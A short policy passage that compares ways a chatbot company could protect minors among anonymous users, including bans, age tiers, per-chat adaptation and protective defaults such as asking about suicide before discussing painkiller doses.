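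A company knows almost nothing about someone who uses a chatbot without signing in. Under a ban that covers minors, the company has to turn this person away or demand proof of age. Under age tiers, it has to give every anonymous adult the teen version unless they prove their age. If the chatbot instead adapts to each user, it can do so only within the current chat. When a boy mentions suicide and comes back two hours later in a new chat, the chatbot has no record of what he said.

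Protective defaults apply to every user from the first message. If someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, the chatbot asks about suicide before it mentions any dose.
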